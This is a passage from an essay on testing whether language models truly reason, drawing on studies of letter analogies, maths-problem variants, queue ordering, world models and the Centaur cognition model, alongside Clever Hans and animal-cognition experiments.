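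Hodel and West (2023), in *Response*, objected that GPT-3 might be reciting its training data. They made up a new alphabet and also had letters move two places instead of one. Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, ran a larger test using alphabets with between 2 and 20 letters moved, and others made of symbols. For example, if *b* and *u* swap places, *b* now follows *t*, so moving the last letter of *qrst* forward one place gives *qrsb*.

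Each of 263 people attempted 14 puzzles. On the simplest kind, people averaged 75.4 per cent correct across all the alphabets, GPT-3 48.8 per cent and GPT-4 45.2 per cent. People did about equally well with every alphabet, while the models did much worse with the altered ones. The contrast was weaker on more complicated puzzles, which people also found hard. When a puzzle had one added complication, such as a longer string, people's accuracy fell to 35.8 per cent and GPT-4's to 27.1 per cent.

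Lewis and Mitchell also altered a puzzle in which the solver fills in the missing entry of a three-by-three grid of digits:

| Version of the grid puzzle | People | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Original, with the last entry missing | 71.5% | 81.0% |
| Symbols instead of digits | 70.4% | 79.2% |
| A randomly chosen entry missing | 77.1% | 47.7% |

Replacing the digits with symbols hardly affected GPT-4, so it wasn't relying on familiar digits. Moving the gap lowered its score by 33 percentage points, even though it correctly identified the gap's location in all nine positions when asked. Perhaps a model trained to continue text has had more practice at supplying the last item than at supplying one in the middle. An evaluator who had tested only the symbol version would have concluded that GPT-4's ability was robust.

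#### Was the problem counting?

In *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024) replied that a scrambled alphabet forces the solver to find each letter's position in a list, and that language models were known to be bad at counting. They gave GPT-4 a tool for running code, without telling it what to use the tool for. GPT-4 often wrote a short program that turned letters into positions, so that a change from *qahv* to *qahm* became a change from 12, 13, 14, 15 to 12, 13, 14, 17. On 120 puzzles, GPT-4 did about as well as people when it had the tool, and much worse when it didn't.

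One type of puzzle was a useful test of this explanation. GPT-4 had to extend a sequence with the letter two places on, and it got nine of ten puzzles wrong. It used code to measure the gap only in the puzzle it got right. In the other nine, it treated the gap as one place.

Of GPT-4's 50 errors with the tool, 23 followed a rule other than the intended one that also fitted the example. If the example sorts a string by swapping its second and fourth letters, a solver might reasonably conclude that the rule is to swap those letters rather than to sort, and so give a different answer on the next string. Webb and colleagues report that 39 per cent of the human errors in Lewis and Mitchell's data were of this kind, against 46 per cent for GPT-4.

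The reply makes a good case that GPT-4 could find the rule and failed for another reason. It is less clear that difficulty finding a letter's position was the only reason. Lewis and Mitchell's models were generally accurate when asked which letter came next in an altered alphabet, yet still did badly on the puzzles. The code also converted the unfamiliar alphabet into ordinary numbers. GPT-4 deserves credit for this conversion, but it then solved the puzzle in a familiar form.

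#### The same puzzles in 2026

Long, Xu and Parhi (2026), in *Alphabet-Sequence Analogical Reasoning Across Large Language Models*, gave the test from that reply to five recent models, with 600 puzzles for each step size:

| Model | One place along | Two places along |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning effort | 99.2% | 97.3% |
| Kimi K3 | 90.5% | 85.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 80.7% | 76.0% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 64.3% | 62.7% |
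| GLM-5.3 | 58.7% | 29.5% |

Four of the five models scored higher on the two-place puzzles than people had in the earlier study (51.5 per cent). A scrambled alphabet is therefore no longer an obstacle for the best models, but models that do well on many ordinary tests still differ in how well they handle it.

A model from 2026 may also have trained on some puzzles of this kind, because the test uses a single scrambled alphabet and such puzzles have been online since 2023. Some of the low scores may be misleading too, because Long and colleagues accepted only the intended answer and so may have marked some reasonable answers wrong. On two-place puzzles that involve repairing a faulty sequence, Qwen scored 3 per cent and GLM 7 per cent. GPT-4 with code had earlier made 20 errors on repair puzzles, and 16 of those answers followed another valid rule.

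### New names and numbers in school mathematics

In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) took 100 problems from GSM8K, a benchmark of school mathematics, and generated 50 variants of each with different names and numbers. The 25 models they tested generally did worse on the variants, which the team interpreted as evidence of limits in the models' logical reasoning.

A model that had memorised the published problems would also do worse on the variants, and a model might do worse by chance. There were 5,000 variants but only 100 originals, so a few lucky answers on the originals could raise a model's score on them by several points. A model that misunderstands one problem may also get all 50 of its variants wrong, so those variants are not independent tests.

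Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, repeated the experiment on 20 of the models, using a statistical method that allows for this. Only eight showed a significant change. They also found that the variants tended to contain larger numbers than the originals, contrary to what the first team had reported. When they allowed for the larger numbers, half of the remaining cases were no longer significant. For five of the eight models, the effect was also not significant under any of the four other prompt formats they tried, two of which had the model write a program to do the arithmetic.

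A drop that isn't significant may still be real, and 100 problems are too few to detect a small drop. The number of models that got worse is also striking, but they all answered the same 100 original problems. If those were slightly easier than their variants, every model's score would tend to fall. The experiment was meant to change only the wording and the particular numbers, but it also changed the size of the numbers.

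Mirzadeh and colleagues had also added irrelevant clauses to some problems. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) reused the same 100 problems and found that distracting material still had some effect, but severely impaired only GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024. The stronger models also handled most changes of format and phrasing. They were worst at recognising when a question had no answer, especially if its premise was impossible.

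### A queue of 1,024 people

In *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Jiang and Zhai (2026) varied the wording and size of reasoning problems. They argue that a claim about competence covers every problem that follows the same rule, so a competent model should answer correctly at every size and in every equivalent wording.

Their main task describes people standing in a line. A prompt lists the names in random order, then gives shuffled comparisons of neighbours, such as "Amy is in front of Bob". It then asks whether the person at one end of the line is in front of the person at the other. A second prompt describes the same line but restates some comparisons in reverse ("Bob is behind Amy") and shuffles everything again. The lines had from 4 to 1,024 people, and at each size the six main models answered 200 matched pairs of prompts.

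Each pair has one of three results. Let *R* be the share of pairs in which both answers are right, *D* the share in which both are wrong, and *U* the share in which exactly one is right. A pair with one right answer contributes half as much to average accuracy as a pair with two, so

average accuracy = R + U/2

With 1,024 people, GPT-4.1 got both answers right in 56.8 per cent of pairs, one right in 32.7 per cent and neither right in 10.5 per cent, so its average accuracy was about 73.1 per cent. With only four people, its average accuracy was 98.3 per cent, and it got both answers right in 97.0 per cent of pairs.

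The separate scores for the two wordings, 77.5 and 68.5 per cent, would not have revealed this. A model with those scores could get both wordings right in anywhere from 46 to 68.5 per cent of pairs, depending on how much its errors overlap. GPT-5 mini is a clearer example. Over all sizes, it scored 70 per cent on one wording and 72 per cent on the other, but in about a third of pairs it got exactly one right. The two scores were close because its gains and losses from the change of wording nearly cancelled out.

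An average of 73 per cent is also less impressive on yes-or-no questions, where random guessing would average 50 per cent. A model that worked out the answer for 46 per cent of the lines and guessed each answer at random for the rest would average 73 per cent. It would get both wordings right in about 60 per cent of pairs (46 + 54/4), slightly more than GPT-4.1 did.

GPT-4.1 was not just guessing at random, however. Across all sizes, it gave the same answer 96.4 per cent of the time when given an identical prompt twice, but only 87.9 per cent of the time when given the two wordings. Shuffling the comparisons without rewording them made little difference. Reversing each comparison but keeping their order reduced agreement to 80.2 per cent.

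The choice of words also affected accuracy. When Jiang and Zhai replaced "in front of" and "behind" with "left" and "right", GPT-4.1's accuracy on the original wording fell from 93.1 to 70.9 per cent across all sizes, and it answered yes to 78 per cent of questions, although the correct answer to half of them was no. Qwen3.5-27B did better with "left" and "right" than with "in front of" and "behind". It was also 87 per cent accurate on comparisons with an invented adjective, such as "more zorbic than". But with invented directions such as "vorpward" and "morpward", every model was inconsistent between the two wordings, even though the prompt stated that the directions were opposites.

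#### What does more reasoning change?

Jiang and Zhai also tested GPT-5.4 at several levels of reasoning effort. On problems with up to 1,024 people, it scored 77.1 per cent on the original wording without reasoning. With high effort, it scored 99.9 per cent on the original wording and 99.4 per cent on the second. With 2,048 people, it still scored 94 per cent on the original wording but 65 per cent on the second, and none of its answers had been cut off.

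At that size, GPT-5.4 gave the same answer to both wordings in 67 per cent of pairs, so it got exactly one right in 33 per cent. The formula implies that it got both right in about 63 per cent, so in nearly all the disagreements it must have got the original right and the second wording wrong. It could evidently answer most of these questions, but something about the second wording sometimes stopped it from doing so.

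Length cannot be the whole explanation, because the second wording also changed at 2,048 people. With up to 1,024 people in this part of the study, the reversed comparisons all came from one end of the line. At 2,048 they came from all along it, mixing "in front of" with "behind". The results don't separate the effect of this mixing from the effect of length. Agreement between wordings also doesn't guarantee that the answers are right. At 2,048 people, answers to the two wordings matched more often at low effort (82.5 per cent) than at high effort, but low-effort accuracy was only 64.5 per cent on one wording and 53 per cent on the other.

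#### A shortcut through the queue

Even a perfect score on this task would be ambiguous, because a solver can answer without working out the order. The question is always about the two people at the ends. Suppose it asks whether Amy is in front of Dan. Only one comparison in the prompt mentions Amy, and if it puts her in front of Bob, she must be first in line, so the answer is yes, whether the line has four people or 2,048. GPT-5.4 may have followed the whole chain or only searched for one name. Jiang and Zhai acknowledge this, and add that a failure therefore need not be a failure of many-step reasoning. The model may have failed to find or interpret one sentence among a thousand.

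A model can easily pick up a shortcut. In an earlier version of their test, the list of names at the top of each prompt was accidentally in the same order as the line. After they trained Qwen3.5-9B on these prompts, it scored at least 99 per cent at every size, up to 2,048. With the names shuffled, it scored 62 per cent on the original wording and 66 on the second, about five points better than before the training. The longer lines hadn't exposed the shortcut because reading the first name off a list works at any length.

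Training without that clue had mixed results. Supervised training, in which the model learns from example answers, brought Qwen3.5-9B to 100 per cent on the kinds of comparison in its training set but left it near chance on "in front of" and "behind", which were not in that set. Reinforcement learning, which rewards the model's own correct answers, raised it from 55.6 to 81.2 per cent on those words, though it remained inconsistent on long lines. The two methods used different data, so their results can't be compared fairly. But the supervised model clearly achieved a perfect score on familiar wording without learning the general rule.

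### Sixteen right answers in a row

Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, made small changes to questions that most people find easy. Their benchmark, from Google, has 136 families of prompts, each with a seed prompt and three variants that change details such as names, clause order or picture layout. One prompt asks how many coffee mugs in the foreground of a picture have no steam rising from them. The team gave 18 models six tries at every prompt, and used the results to estimate how often each model would answer all four prompts in a family correctly on four tries each, or 16 correct answers in all.

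The top five models were right 96 to 98 per cent of the time on a single try. On average, they got all 16 tries right for 85.8 per cent of families, from 80.5 per cent for Gemini 4 Carbon to 92.4 per cent for GPT-6.2 Astra.

If a model were right 97 per cent of the time and its errors were independent, it would get all 16 tries right in only 61 per cent of families (0.97¹⁶). The real figure is much higher, so the errors must cluster. If the model instead always failed on a random 3 per cent of prompts and never on the rest, it would complete 88.5 per cent of families (0.97⁴). The top models are much closer to this second case. They fail mostly on a small number of particular prompts, so they are less erratic than a requirement of 16 right answers might suggest.

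#### How were the questions chosen?

The team kept a seed prompt only if at least one of five earlier models had failed on it at least once in four tries. The variants had to meet a similar standard, with two more models added. The results therefore don't estimate how often models fail on easy questions in everyday use, where the rate is probably much lower. Sixteen of the 18 models came out after the team finished collecting prompts, so their mistakes did not determine which prompts it kept. But newer models often share weaknesses with older ones, and the selection would favour prompts that expose those weaknesses.

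People answered the seed prompts correctly in 90.8 per cent of attempts, less often than the top models. They had one attempt each, without a calculator or other tools. The team attributed every wrong answer to the person rather than to an unclear question. The 90.8 per cent figure also depends on selection, because the team had removed every seed that fewer than three of four people solved. Before this removal, accuracy was 80.3 per cent.

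Nobody asked people to answer all four prompts in a family four times, so no human figure is comparable to the 85.8 per cent. If people's errors were independent, 90.8 per cent accuracy would give 16 right answers in a row only 21 per cent of the time, though their errors would surely cluster as well. The comparison shows that people and the best models fail on different questions, but not that people are more reliable on these questions overall. Among all the seeds the team first wrote, people did best on those testing vision and worst on mathematics, while the models did the reverse.

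#### Missing ability or inconsistent use?

Kelly and colleagues conclude that the top models rarely fail for lack of the underlying ability, because the models were right at least once in practically every family. That is a lenient test of ability, since one right answer in 16 is enough to pass. A model would pass even if it counted the objects in one picture correctly and always miscounted those in another.

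GPT-6.2 Astra got 97.9 per cent of prompts right at least once in four tries and 97.5 per cent right on all four. Its answers hardly varied between tries, and there were about 11 prompts it almost never got right. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, the weakest of the 18 models, got 83.6 per cent right at least once but only 52.6 per cent right every time, so it often failed on prompts it could answer. Averaged over all the models, about half of the shortfall on the 16-try measure came from prompts that a model failed every time, and half from prompts it sometimes got right.

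When a model always fails a prompt, that doesn't usually suggest it lacks a whole skill, such as counting. A model that failed on one prompt in a family was only slightly more likely to fail on the others. Among the 12 best models, 61 to 85 per cent of the families with any failure had failures on just one prompt. Different models also tended to fail on the same prompt. In one family about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same variant. That variant accounted for 78 failed tries, compared with 11 for the other three prompts combined.

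Such a prompt probably contains a difficulty that the related prompts lack, although the team meant them all to be equally hard. For example, partly hidden or overlapping objects repeatedly caused errors. If that is the difficulty, the models can count objects in plain view but are bad at counting overlapping ones, and whether to call this a missing ability depends on how broadly "counting" is defined. Harding and Sharadin's warning about models that succeed over only a narrow range of queries applies here too.

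Giving a model more time to reason also helps to tell the two explanations apart. If it has an ability but uses it carelessly, more reasoning should help. On mathematical and symbolic tasks, Gemini 4 Carbon got all 16 tries right for 55.1 per cent of families at low effort and 97.5 per cent at high effort. On vision tasks, its score rose only from 66.8 to 69.9 per cent. Most of its failures on mathematical and symbolic tasks were therefore failures to use an ability it had. The failures on vision tasks look more like a real limit, at least for a model without tools, and errors of visual perception made up 73 per cent of all wrong answers.

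Some errors resembled those in base 9. In about 8 per cent of the wrong answers, the model had accepted a false premise or solved the well-known version of a puzzle, missing the detail that made this one different. Kelly and colleagues had Claude Fable 5.2, one of the models tested, classify the wrong answers, and a second model agreed with it about the cause in 84 per cent of cases.

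## Which unusual inputs reveal how a model works?

The informative inputs are the ones Harding and Sharadin recommended, on which rival explanations of the model's behaviour predict different answers. An input can be hard or strange without showing how a model arrives at its answer. Partly hidden objects made Google's counting questions hard for many models, but that difficulty alone doesn't show how the models counted. Similarly, if someone adds a line of poetry after each sum and both adding programs ignore it, the addition doesn't help to find out which program has the table.

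### How much is one unusual item worth?

Suppose a model is using either a general rule or a shortcut. On ordinary items, the general rule gives the right answer 97 per cent of the time and the shortcut 95 per cent. On one carefully chosen unusual item, the figures are 90 and 20 per cent. (All these numbers are invented.)

The likelihood ratio compares how probable a result is under each explanation. A right answer to an ordinary item has a ratio of 97/95, or about 1.02, so it hardly favours the general rule at all. A right answer to the unusual item has a ratio of 90/20, or 4.5. When answers are independent, their ratios multiply, so the number *n* of ordinary successes that would provide as much evidence as one unusual success is given by

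(0.97/0.95)ⁿ = 4.5, so n = ln 4.5 / ln(0.97/0.95) ≈ 72

Even a model that has the general rule would get 72 ordinary items right in a row only about 11 per cent of the time. Each wrong answer would favour the shortcut by 5 to 3, cancelling the evidence from about 25 right answers. If the model has the general rule, one unusual item provides as much evidence as about 235 ordinary ones, measured by the logarithm of the likelihood ratio averaged over right and wrong answers. But an unusual item on which both explanations predict 60 per cent accuracy provides no evidence, however many times the tester uses it.

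A wrong answer to the unusual item favours the shortcut over the general rule by 8 to 1. But the model may have the general rule and be hindered by the item's format. For example, the item might be a large sum spelled out in words, "fifty-eight plus sixty-seven", given to a model that handles number words badly. To check this, the tester needs a matched control item, which has the same odd format but which the shortcut can handle. A small sum in words, "twenty-three plus thirty-four", would do:

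| Explanation | Ordinary item | Large sum in words | Small sum in words (control) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General rule | 97% | 90% | 90% |
| Shortcut | 95% | 20% | 90% |
| General rule, hindered by the format | 97% | 25% | 25% |

Without the control, a failure on the large sum hardly separates the last two explanations, because its probability is 80 per cent under the shortcut and 75 per cent under the hindered rule. If the model fails on the large sum but gets the small one right, the shortcut is nearly four times as likely as the hindered rule to produce that result (72 against 19 per cent). If the model fails on both, the hindered rule is seven times as likely as the shortcut to produce that result (56 against 8 per cent).

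### What Clever Hans could see

In Berlin in the early 1900s, a horse called Clever Hans seemed to do arithmetic, read a clock and identify composers, tapping out his answers with a hoof. Some observers suspected that his owner, Wilhelm von Osten, was signalling to him. But Mitchell recounts in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)* that Hans could still answer when von Osten was away, and that many experts concluded he could think. Testing Hans without his owner was unusual, but it ruled out only signals from von Osten. Hans would have passed whether he was calculating or picking up cues from whoever questioned him.

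The psychologist Oskar Pfungst tested these two explanations by having questioners hold up cards with numbers on them, sometimes without looking at the cards. He reported in 1907 that Hans tapped the right number 98 per cent of the time when the questioner knew it and 8 per cent when the questioner did not. A horse that could read numbers would have done equally well in both conditions.

Pfungst also put large blinders on Hans, who sometimes managed to see the questioner despite them. Hans was right in 89 per cent of the trials in which he saw the questioner, and in 6 per cent of those in which he could not. Since he wore the blinders in both cases, discomfort from them doesn't explain the difference.

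Pfungst then identified the cue. Questioners bent forward slightly to watch the hoof, and their heads moved up a little when the count reached the right number. Pfungst could start and stop the tapping himself by making these movements deliberately. Hans's real ability was reading tiny movements that people did not notice they were making.

### Traps for monkeys and apes

In *Intentional Systems in Cognitive Ethology* (1983), the philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed a general method for such cases. An animal's everyday behaviour usually fits both a sophisticated explanation and a simple one, so the experimenter should create a situation in which the two predict different behaviour. For example, the call that vervet monkeys give when they see a leopard might be a warning to others or a yelp of fear, and both explanations predict that a monkey in a group will call. But a lone male travelling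 between groups has nobody to warn. Dennett reported that such males climb a tree in silence when they see a leopard, which is evidence against the fear explanation.

The silence doesn't show that a vervet thinks about what other monkeys know, because the rule "call if others are near" would produce the same behaviour. Philosophers and psychologists have long argued over a similar difficulty with apes, which the philosopher Robert Lurz called the logical problem. A low-ranking chimpanzee will often take food that a dominant rival cannot see and leave food that the rival can. It may understand what the rival sees, or it may have learned that rivals tend to fight over food when nothing stands between the food and their eyes. To work out what a rival sees, the chimpanzee must use observable facts, such as where the rival's eyes are pointing, and a rule about behaviour can use the same facts.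 More experiments with ordinary barriers therefore don't separate the two explanations.

In 1998 the psychologist Cecilia Heyes proposed a test with two pairs of goggles, one see-through and one opaque, that differed on the outside only in an arbitrary feature such as rim colour. An ape would try on each pair, then watch people wearing them. It would never have seen how anyone else behaved in the goggles, so it could not have learned a rule from watching others. If it treated only the person in the see-through pair as able to see, it would have to be drawing on its own experience.

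Senju and colleagues (2011) ran a version with 18-month-old children. Some had worn an opaque blindfold, and others had worn one that looked the same but was see-through. They then watched a blindfolded adult while someone removed a toy from its hiding place. Only the children who had worn the opaque blindfold seemed to expect the adult to search where the toy had been. In 2019 Kano and colleagues adapted the test for great apes, replacing the blindfold with one of two barriers that looked the same from a distance. Close up, one was opaque and the other was see-through. Apes that had experienced the opaque barrier tended to look towards the place where an actor behind it would wrongly expect to find an object, but apes that had experienced the see-through one did not.

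These results count against the explanation that the apes were using rules learned by watching others. But Lurz had already pointed out that an ape might learn from its own experience that the opaque barrier blocks the line between eyes and objects, and then apply its old rule about lines of gaze without any notion of seeing. The evidence also depends on where the apes looked, and similar looking tests have replicated poorly in people.

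### Images made to divide the models

Heyes had to find the informative situation by reasoning, but when the rival explanations are computer programs, a search can find it automatically. Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte used such a search in *Controversial stimuli* (2020) to compare neural networks as models of human vision. On ordinary pictures the networks mostly gave the same labels as people and as one another, so those pictures could not show which network was most like a person.

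The researchers therefore started with an image and kept adjusting its pixels until two networks confidently classified it differently, for example as a 3 and a 7. They made hundreds of these images, some for networks that recognise handwritten digits and some for networks that recognise objects in small photographs. People then judged how likely each image was to contain each digit or kind of object. The two networks' classifications couldn't both match people's judgements, so each image tested which network came closer.

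The networks that best predicted people's judgements had learned something about which images are likely, not just which label goes with each image. None of them fully explained the judgements. The method can therefore show that one model is closer to human vision than another even when neither fully matches it, but it can only compare models that someone has already built.

Controversial images differ from adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly to fool one network. Voudouris, Cheke and Schulz, in *Bringing comparative cognition approaches to AI systems*, treat adversarial examples as a modern case of Clever Hans, because changes that people cannot see can make a network's accuracy collapse. That shows the network doesn't recognise objects as people do. But with adversarial examples the experimenter has to assume that the original label is still correct, whereas Golan and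 colleagues asked people what they saw in the controversial images.

### Ordering things without the word "bigger"

If A is bigger than B and B is bigger than C, then A is bigger than C. Drawing this conclusion is called transitive inference, and psychologists have tested it in animals from rats to wasps. *Position* reports a series of such tests on OpenAI's GPT-4o, each giving the model a little less help than the last.

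GPT-4o got the simplest questions right every time. The researchers then ranked seven items, gave the model the six comparisons between neighbouring items in a single prompt, and asked about every pair. It scored 97 per cent when the items were animals in their true order of size, 92 per cent when they were random strings of characters, and 78 per cent when they were animals in reverse order, with comparisons that might include a mouse being bigger than a dog.

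The reversed list is the most informative of the three. A model that ignored the prompt and answered from the real sizes of animals would do well on the true order and get nearly everything wrong on the reversed one, while a model that used only the prompt would do equally well on both. GPT-4o was much closer to the prompt-only model. It would score 78 per cent (0.85 × 92) on the reversed list if it answered from real sizes on about 15 per cent of the questions and otherwise did as well as it had with random strings.

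Like people, pigeons and monkeys, GPT-4o did better on pairs that were further apart in the order. A solver that linked the comparisons one by one should do worse on those pairs, since they take more steps. GPT-4o might instead have placed the items along something like a scale. But pairs that are far apart also more often include the first or last item, which a solver can place from a single comparison, like the person at the end of Jiang and Zhai's queue.

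The last test dropped the word "bigger" and copied a task designed for animals. GPT-4o saw two unrelated words, chose one, and was told whether its choice was correct. Seven words formed six neighbouring pairs, in which A was correct against B, B against C, and so on, and each pair appeared ten times. GPT-4o learned the pairs within three to five showings. It then had to choose between words it had never seen together, such as B and F, and was right 40 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The researchers conclude that GPT-4o lacked a capacity for transitive inference that generalised across tasks.

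This test lacked a matched control. The feedback was consistent with a ranking of the words, but also with six separate facts about which word to pick in each pair. A model that could reason well about order might therefore not have inferred that there was one. The researchers could have repeated the trials after telling GPT-4o that the words were ranked. If it had then succeeded, that would have meant it had originally failed to detect the order rather than to reason about it.

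Success on the original task would have been ambiguous too. Some psychological models of animal learning, in which each reward makes an item slightly more attractive, choose B over F without any reasoning about order. The task is unusual for a language model, but neither success nor failure would have shown how the language model worked.

### Does a model that gives directions have a map?

A model can take a legal next step almost every time even if it keeps no record of the situation. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) illustrate this in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* with a game in which two players drop discs into seven columns until the grid is full. If each column holds 1,000 discs, a program that picks a column at random makes a legal move from more than 99 per cent of positions.

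The Myhill–Nerode theorem shows what kind of test would expose the program. In any system with a finite set of states and fixed rules for moving between them, any two states that really differ have some sequence of moves that is legal from one but not from the other. The sequence may be long. If the first column holds 990 discs on one board and 995 on another, one more disc will fit in that column on both boards, but six more will fit only on the first.

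Vafa and colleagues built two tests on this idea. The compression test takes two sequences that lead to the same state and checks whether the model allows the same continuations after both. The distinction test takes two sequences that lead to different states and checks whether the model allows the continuations that tell them apart.

They then trained transformers on directions for trips in Manhattan, using the pickup and drop-off points of real taxi rides. One model saw only shortest routes, another saw routes that were shortest under slightly altered distances, and a third saw random walks. Nearly every next turn that the models predicted was possible, and the first model found the true shortest route for 97 per cent of new trips. To see whether the models could recover from an unexpected turn, the researchers sometimes replaced a model's chosen turn with another legal one. The columns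 for detours give the share of trips that still followed real streets to the destination when each turn had a given chance of replacement:

| Training routes | Compression score | No detours | 1% chance | 10% chance | 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 0.10 | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% |
| Shortest, altered distances | 0.05 | 96% | 52% | 3% | 0% |
| Random walks | 0.50 | 99% | 99% | 100% | 97% |

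A navigator with an accurate map could handle all of these detours, so the first two models were evidently not using one to choose their turns. They may still have contained some of the map's information. A simple classifier could identify the current intersection from the first model's internal activity 91 per cent of the time.

The third model's results are harder to interpret. It handled nearly all the detours until more than half of its turns were replaced, yet its compression score was only 0.50, where a true map would score 1. When the researchers drew a map from its routes, it contained impossible streets, including some that would have to pass over others. Part of the discrepancy may come from the scoring. The compression test counts a turn as allowed if the model gives it more than a 1 per cent chance, while the detour test follows only the turn the model thinks most likely. A model's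 map can therefore contain many small errors that seldom affect its routes.

The team also gave language models puzzles about seating three people. GPT-4 solved every puzzle in which the clues fixed the whole arrangement. But when two sets of clues left the same arrangements possible, it often accepted different further clues after each set, so its compression score was only 0.21.

#### Kepler or Newton?

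Johannes Kepler described planetary orbits as ellipses with the sun at one focus. Isaac Newton explained them by a force that depends on the planets' masses and their distance from the sun. A model could use either method and predict the same positions for a planet on an undisturbed orbit. If something knocked the planet off course, their predictions would differ. A model that fitted an ellipse to the whole path would make errors because it included positions from before the knock, while a model that calculated forces would need only the last few positions.

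Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, distinguished between the methods by giving a model a new task instead of a disturbed orbit. They trained a transformer on 10 million simulated solar systems until it predicted positions almost perfectly (R² above 0.9999). They then trained it a little further to predict the force on each planet and studied how it generalised to new cases. A model that already used forces to predict orbits should learn this easily.

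The model's predictions were poor. The researchers took its predictions for five samples of solar systems and used a program to search for a formula that fit each set. The program found five different formulas, none of them Newton's. One left out distance and used only the cosine of the cosine of a multiple of one mass. As a control, the researchers trained a model that received the true masses, positions and velocities. The search recovered Newton's law from that model's predictions each time, so the training examples were good enough to learn the law from.

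The control did not test the format in which the first model received its data. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues point out in *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) that the original study divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and gave each bin its own token. At the start of training, tokens for neighbouring bins were no more alike than tokens for distant ones. The model never fully learned which bins were close together, so it had no reliable measure of distance and could hardly calculate a force that depends on it.

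Liu and colleagues gave transformers the coordinates as ordinary numbers and added noise during training to keep small errors from building up. Transformers that could use a long stretch of earlier positions fitted ellipses, while those that could use only the most recent positions developed internal representations of force. The original model's format therefore affected what it learned, not just what it could show on the test. Vafa and colleagues were right that their model had not found Newton's law, but their result doesn't mean that transformers trained to predict orbits can't find it.

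They found a similar pattern in the board game Othello. When they trained a model to reconstruct the board from a list of moves, it often got pieces wrong but produced a board with the same legal next moves as the real one. We would expect this from Dalla Riva's theorem, since a model trained to predict legal moves gains nothing from distinguishing boards that allow the same moves.

### Does Centaur follow the instructions?

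Centaur is a language model trained to predict what people will do in psychology experiments. Its developers further trained Meta's Llama 3.1 on more than 10 million choices by over 60,000 people in 160 experiments, all written out as text. Centaur predicted the choices of new participants better than most models that psychologists had designed for particular tasks, and its developers presented it as a step towards a unified theory of cognition.

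People's choices are partly predictable from their earlier choices, whatever the task. Someone who has pressed the left button five times may well press it again. A model could exploit such habits without using any information about the task. *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks* (2025) reports that Centaur still beat the specialised models when its prompt didn't describe the task, but did worse than them on other tasks when the history of choices was missing.

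Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, tested Centaur on the four tasks where it had best matched people. They deleted the instructions in one condition, kept only the sequence of choices in another, and replaced the instructions with an order always to output the letter J in a third. They then measured the probability Centaur gave to each participant's actual choices. Centaur still beat the specialised models on all four tasks when the instructions were deleted or replaced with the order to output J, and on two tasks when it saw only the choices. Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur relies on superficial statistical cues and does not truly understand instructions.

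The experiment measured Centaur's agreement with people's choices, whether or not those were correct, but Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking?* reported that Centaur kept choosing the correct answers when given the false instruction "Please choose option A". Centaur did significantly better with its original prompts than in any of the altered conditions. Chris Burr of the Alan Turing Institute told Live Science that four tasks did not refute the broader research programme, but that Liu and Ding had done enough to shift the burden of proof.

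The false instruction is less informative than it looks, because a model that understood it might give the same predictions. Centaur predicts what a participant will do, and the rest of the prompt showed what that participant had been doing. If the instructions are to always press J and the participant keeps pressing other keys, a good predictor should infer that this participant isn't following them. A better test would use the first choice, before any history exists, or real participants who had received that instruction and obeyed it. Deleting the instructions has a similar weakness, because the remaining text still described each trial, including the points the participant won and could have won, and a reader could work out much of the task from that.

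#### Keeping the format and removing the content

A more informative prompt would keep the choices and the layout but remove what the participant saw. Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, made such prompts by replacing details with vague phrases such as "a shape" or "some points". They used smaller models trained on the same data as Centaur, not Centaur itself, and measured how much of each model's advantage over guessing survived:

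retention = (ln k − loss with the altered prompt) / (ln k − loss with the original prompt)

Here *k* is the number of options and ln *k* is the loss from guessing evenly among them. With two options, this loss is 0.69. If a model's loss rises from 0.50 to 0.53 when the prompt changes, it keeps about 84 per cent of its advantage over guessing.

Averaged over eight models and 27 experiments, retention was 0.84 without instructions, −0.12 with the content masked and −0.26 with only the history of choices. A model that relied only on the history, or only on the history and layout, should have kept most of its advantage when the content was masked. Oh and Gobet conclude that the models use what participants saw and were told about their results. The earlier finding that history was enough held on the two tasks of this kind from that study, but not on average.

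The negative scores are a reason for some caution. A model that had only lost information could still guess evenly and score zero, so scores below zero mean that the models were confidently wrong. Some of the loss may have come from the strange format, because the models had never seen prompts full of phrases like "a shape". Swapping in real details from other trials would have removed the useful information while keeping the text familiar.

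Oh and Gobet also shuffled the order of earlier trials, a test that avoids this problem. In one experiment, people picked the odd one out of three objects. The trials were independent, and shuffling them hardly changed the models' predictions. In another, people chose between smaller rewards now and larger ones later, and each offer depended on the previous answer. Shuffling these trials did change the predictions, as it should. The test used only one experiment of each kind.

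The two sides agree more than their conclusions suggest. Liu and Ding showed that Centaur depends surprisingly little on the instructions, and Oh and Gobet found the same for their smaller models. But Oh and Gobet's results with masked prompts are evidence against the stronger claim that such models ignore the task altogether, at least if the smaller models work as Centaur does.

#### What happens when Centaur plays alone?

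In Centaur's usual test, the prompt contains the participant's real choices up to that point. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues, 2025) replaced these with Centaur's own earlier choices. Suppose a participant chooses one option 55 times and then switches to the other for 45 more. The rule "repeat the last choice" correctly predicts 98 of the 99 choices after the first. But a program that follows this rule with its own choices as the history will never switch.

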